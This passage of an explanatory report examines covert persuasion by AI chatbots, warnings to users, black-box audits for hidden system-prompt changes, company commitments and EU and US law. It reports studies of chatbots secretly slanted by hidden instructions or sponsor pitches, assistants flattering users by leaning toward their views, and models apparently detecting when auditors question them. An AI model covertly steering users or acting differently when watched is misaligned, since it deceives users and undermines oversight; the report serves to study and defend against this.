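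The UBI experiment provides little evidence that familiarity greatly increases persuasion. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first month. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted it and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Could small effects change a whole population?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing a chatbot's instructions. Most users give the chatbot few opportunities to persuade them, and a passing remark has little effect on those who encounter it. Raising politics more often or arguing harder would make the persuasion stronger but easier to notice. The covert persuasion had about as large an effect as campaign advertisements have on how people rate candidates, which political scientists regard as small.

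That argument is strongest for subjects that users rarely mention. It is weaker for shopping, because a person who asks which phone to buy has already given the assistant a chance to influence the choice.

Small effects can also decide close votes, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose 5 million people vote on a state ballot measure, 8% of them consult a chatbot about it, and three quarters of those, or 300,000 voters, use the same one. If that chatbot shifted their vote by 1 percentage point, the favoured side would gain 3,000 votes, or 0.06% of the total. A shift of 21 points would add 63,000 votes, or about 1.3%, enough to reverse many close results.

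The real-world effect would probably be well below 21 points. The researchers measured that figure minutes after an openly persuasive conversation in which the chatbot argued against each participant's existing view. A chatbot that pushed everyone the same way would talk to many voters who already agreed with it. But neither figure comes from undecided voters who chose to ask for help, and they may take an answer more seriously than people who come across a passing remark about UBI.

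Both terms in the equation are larger in obscure contests, because more of the people who consult a chatbot ask it how to vote, and fewer already have an opinion that would lead them to resist its answer. Fewer people vote in these contests, and a large AI company may not care who wins most of them, but an accidental slant in the chatbot's answers could still affect the result.

According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to play down their influence by pointing out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people replied that a small part of a service used by billions could still shape elections. This argument is stronger for chatbots because many people use the same few. Thousands of people who discuss a ballot measure with their neighbours will hear different errors, many of which cancel out. If most of them ask ChatGPT instead, the same error could push them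 all in one direction. However, Timoneda's audit found that assistants often lean towards the user's own view, so some of the shifts could still cancel out.

Chatbots are also reaching more people. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share has risen slightly since 2025, and more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. Users still don't trust chatbots entirely. Among Americans who ever get news from them, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

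The hardest possibility to test is slow change over years. In the UBI experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, but eight weeks with a handful of mentions is a short trial. What happens over a longer period depends largely on how fast each month's persuasion fades. If each month adds an amount *a*, and a fraction *r* of the existing effect survives into the next month, the total approaches

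a / (1 − r)

The social media pilot and the UK political experiments suggest that about 40% of an effect survives a month. If so, *a* would have to be about 0.024 for the total to reach 0.034 SD in two months, and the total would level off at 0.04 SD however long the persuasion continued. If nothing faded, *a* would be 0.017 and the total would reach 0.2 SD within a year. The actual total may fall between these, because about 15% of the AI's effect in the contest with debaters and canvassers remained after five to ten months, more than a survival rate of 40% a month would leave. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first to measure how much of the covert effect lasted, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

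## Warnings, audits, company rules and law

Most people who received biased writing suggestions or a concealed sales pitch did not notice the slant, so users often need help from others. Teachers can warn them, researchers can test the assistant's answers, developers can promise not to slant those answers, and regulators can fine developers that do. Each safeguard has a weakness. For example, a warning doesn't help a user who can't act on it, and an audit can miss a slant that appears only for certain people.

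### Warnings before a conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can persuade or manipulate if someone prompts them to.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, people who had read a warning changed their views 48% less (plus or minus about 11 percentage points) than people who hadn't.

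The benefit looks smaller in points. Warnings reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100, roughly a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is very imprecise. It may also include some chance drift back towards the middle of the scale, which no warning could prevent, so the warning may have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

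Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no measurable difference. That is useful because a school or library can give a general warning without knowing a particular product's slant. The warnings did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings on people whose beliefs a chatbot was trying to correct. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 was instructed to stay truthful and had three turns to argue for the economists' view.

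Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group read the same warning, plus information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in this group read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers used only true information about Altman.

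Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training text and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, which therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. A third warning, which said only that AI systems may have biases despite their designers' efforts, made almost no difference (0.017 SD), according to the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

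### Why some warnings work

The general warning worked in Orchinik and Rand's experiments and failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's participants read that a model can have motives and that someone may have told it to manipulate them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read about a flaw that developers were trying to fix. Under the Persuasion Knowledge Model, the first message should produce more resistance, because a technical flaw isn't an attempt to persuade. But the two teams also used different topics, and no experiment has varied only this wording.

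The successful warnings also came before an open argument about a single issue, where a suspicious person can object. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A writer who accepts half a sentence from autocomplete has no opponent to argue with. A shopper who learns that a novel is sponsored still has to choose a novel, and people have little wish to object when an assistant flatters them. This could explain why warnings failed for autocomplete and flattering chatbots, and why sponsorship labels had so little effect.

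*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that AI persuaded people less after they had spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They also scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, but neither those scores nor their trust in AI explained their resistance, so knowing more about AI may not be what protects people.

Warnings can also make people less likely to accept a chatbot's correct claims. Among people who had strongly held one of the mistaken economic beliefs, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore make supporters harder to correct, and the two accounts of Altman show that a critic can truthfully present the same company as hostile to either party. A better warning would help people reject weak claims and still accept sound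 ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether theirs does this, or whether it still works after someone has seen it many times.

### Detecting a change without access to the model

An auditor usually can't inspect a commercial assistant's instructions or its network, but can question it repeatedly. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test by Levin and colleagues to detect changes in how a model answers on a sensitive subject. An auditor who wanted to monitor answers about immigration would proceed as follows:

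1. Write several open questions about immigration, ask each one many times and save the answers as a baseline.
2. Ask the same questions the same number of times a month later.
3. Use a separate model to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Average the lists for each month, and calculate how similar the two averages are.
5. Shuffle the answers to each question at random between the two months and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
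6. Count how often a random shuffle makes the two averages at least as different as they really were.

The similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, *A* and *B*:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

A value of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The shuffles show how much the similarity varies by chance. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce averages as different as the real ones, the probability of getting a difference that large by chance is about 0.012. Kröger and Barkett count any probability below 0.05 as a change.

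The auditors tried the test on Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GPT-4o and a smaller version of GPT-4o, adding religious or political instructions to the system prompt. Some instructions told the model to believe a conspiracy theory, such as that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, but not to mention this belief. The auditors' questions covered politics in general and never raised the theory. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. For Grok, the auditors tested only one change to the real prompt, towards a conservative Christian worldview.

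A positive result means only that the answers changed. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt could trigger the test. To find out whether the change favours one side, an auditor can use matched requests, such as one for the best case for a higher minimum wage and one for the best case against it. If the essays in favour became shorter and weaker while the essays against stayed the same, the change favours opponents of the increase.

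Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. An auditor who checked ten subjects every week would run 520 tests a year, and at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 26 of them would be positive even if the assistant had not changed. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but the auditor then needs more answers to detect a small slant.

### What an audit can miss

An assistant that already favoured a party when the auditor collected the baseline can keep favouring it without triggering the test. Matched questions may reveal this slant, but using them reopens the dispute about what counts as neutral.

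Personalised answers are harder for auditors to find. A new account has no history, so an assistant that tells liberals and conservatives different things may give the auditor an answer that neither group gets. Timoneda partly addressed this by having scripted users reveal their opinions first, but seven scripted turns are a poor substitute for a year of stored conversations.

A slant may also appear rarely. If an assistant inserts a partisan remark in one answer out of 200, an auditor needs about 600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once:

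1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%.

A single odd remark would prove little. If it appeared only for voters in one district during the last week of a campaign, an auditor elsewhere might never see it. Models may also detect an audit, since the ones Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually inferred that a researcher was asking.

Published system prompts and outside access to conversation logs could fill some of these gaps.

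| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, matched questions | A change in answers or unequal treatment of two sides, whatever the cause | Slant that affects only some users or appears rarely |
| Published system prompts | The developer's instructions, in its own words | Post-training, the choice of sources and unpublished edits |
| Outside access to logs | What the assistant told real users, including personalised answers | Why it gave those answers |

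Published prompts made The New York Times' test of Grok possible. But Kröger and Barkett could not study the altered prompt behind Grok's replies about "white genocide", because xAI never published it. Levin's test, originally designed to find out whether a service uses a known prompt, offers a partial check. An auditor could run the model with the published prompt and compare its answers with the product's. Web search and memory might also make the answers differ, so a mismatch would justify further questions but would not prove that there was a hidden instruction.

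Logs come closest to showing what people received, but they contain private conversations and the company controls them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. This access extends to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or part of it, as one of those services.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

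OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover.

Models should answer questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. A user who mentions going to church and then asks about abortion should therefore get the same position as anyone else.

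The Spec's guidance on user autonomy tries to avoid both flattery and paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. By the same reasoning, an assistant could explain the arguments for universal basic income but should not steer someone towards it because it predicts they would agree after enough thought.

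OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to "intentionally compromise objectivity", and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. Mowshowitz found the Spec's "red-line principles", which include the promise about system messages, unchanged in October. A copy of an earlier version of the Spec on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, also rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation".

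Outside developers have more freedom, within limits. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec let them adjust an assistant's style and content but not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Developers who broke OpenAI's policies could lose access to its models. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

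The promise about system messages is the most specific of these commitments, but it covers only intentional instructions, so it would not cover a slant that came from raters or training text. The general rule on objectivity does apply to such a slant, but only as a goal for the model's behaviour.

In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company says it rewards such responses during training and repeats the principle in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude's website. Answers are meant to help users reach their own conclusions, not steer them towards a viewpoint.

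### Evidence that companies keep their promises

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, and reports that newer models comply more often. Because these tests measure a model's behaviour, they can't confirm that OpenAI keeps a promise about its own conduct, such as never hiding a political instruction in ChatGPT's prompt.

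Timoneda's audit is less encouraging. By March 2026, OpenAI already had a rule that only an explicit instruction could override objectivity. In September, GPT-5.5 still leaned towards views users had revealed, although none had asked it to take their side. The October Spec restates the rule, but only a new audit could show whether behaviour has changed.

Anthropic tests how even-handedly Claude argues opposite sides and publishes the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has released the method and data, so outsiders can repeat the test. Three outside organisations are also reviewing how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

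Those scores don't show whether Claude gives its own view more readily to some users than to others. A later model, Opus 4.8, did so in Timoneda's audit.

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. In January 2025, OpenAI edited a policy document to remove a statement that AI models should aim to be politically unbiased. A spokesperson said the edit was meant to "streamline" the text and pointed to the Model Spec's commitment to objectivity, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*.

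### Persuasion in safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle their models' most dangerous capabilities, but these frameworks differ on persuasion. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a major risk in its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in the April 2025 version and left the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

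The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code and the frameworks concern severe or large-scale harm, so a chatbot that shifted a few voters' views by one point might never reach their thresholds.

Anthropic tests whether customers could use Claude for political manipulation. In simulated conversations with people running influence campaigns, its models responded appropriately 90% to 94% of the time. It also tested whether models could run such a campaign by themselves. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more advanced model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half. These tests don't measure whether a developer would bias its own assistant.

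### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to prove every condition in the table. The table's examples are a shopping assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's $7 novel, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and a chatbot whose answers lean slightly towards one party.

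| Condition | Hidden promotion of a novel | Slight political slant |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, if it presents a paid pitch as neutral advice | Possibly, if the developer hid an instruction; doubtful if the slant came from training text |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Probably, since many shoppers changed their choice | Doubtful if the effect is small |
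| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably, because shoppers lacked a relevant fact | Doubtful, because voters have other sources |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, in some cases | Perhaps a few, whom nobody could identify |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | No | Hard to prove |

The last condition excludes most everyday influence. Secretly promoting an unsuitable loan or a useless medicine could meet it, but secretly promoting a novel could not. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health and financial interests, but not changed votes. It also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

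EU consumer law fits the novel better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading when it is likely to affect a purchase, and it specifically bans undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. Neither rule requires significant harm.

The EU has had separate rules on political advertising since October 2025. They cover messages on behalf of a political actor, as well as messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or legislation. The rules normally apply only if the message is paid for, part of a campaign or produced through in-house activities. Political advertisements need a label that identifies the sponsor, and advertisers face strict limits on using personal data to target people.

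A party that paid for favourable chatbot answers would probably fall under these rules. A developer that instructed its own chatbot to favour a candidate might too, although it could argue that the answers were editorial content, which the rules exempt unless someone has paid for it. The rules would not cover an accidental slant, because nobody designed it to influence a vote.

### American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The commission asks whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In a 2015 policy statement, it applied this test to advertisements that look like independent content. An assistant that presented a paid recommendation as neutral advice would probably fail the test. A clear label might satisfy the commission, even though labels did little to make choices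 neutral again in Salvi's experiment.

A political slant is much harder to regulate. The First Amendment gives companies broad freedom to express political opinions. Federal disclaimer rules for online political advertising mainly cover messages that someone has paid to place or promote on someone else's site or app, so they wouldn't normally cover a developer's own chatbot. If a company advertised its assistant as neutral while secretly slanting its answers, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company had deceived customers about the product. Such a case would give published promises some legal force, but officials would have to decide what counts as neutral.

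In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and doesn't address hidden advertising. Under the order, these models should answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended slant therefore doesn't clearly break the rule. Developers can show compliance partly by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

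### Neutrality rules and government pressure

Critics can argue that such rules let governments steer answers in the name of neutrality. The order's text supports this concern. Fortune (2025) reports that the order bars models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and its named example is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the president's opponents. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A company that sells similar models to government agencies and the public might change both versions to keep its government contracts.

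The order's defenders can reply that a government, like any customer, may specify what it buys, and that private users remain free to choose another product. Anthropic also says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so not all neutrality work began with pressure from the administration. But companies can face pressure even without a rule. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* argues that attacks from the right over alleged bias make any work on elections fraught for AI companies.

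The risk that officials will use a rule to influence an assistant's answers depends on what the rule requires. Making companies reveal payments or publish system prompts gives officials little say over an answer about immigration, but requiring neutrality gives them much more, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and researchers who measure slant disagree about that. Disclosure is therefore the safer requirement, although it will miss slants that nobody wrote down. Independent auditors can look for those by asking an assistant the same questions repeatedly, which would also reveal changes a company made to please a government.
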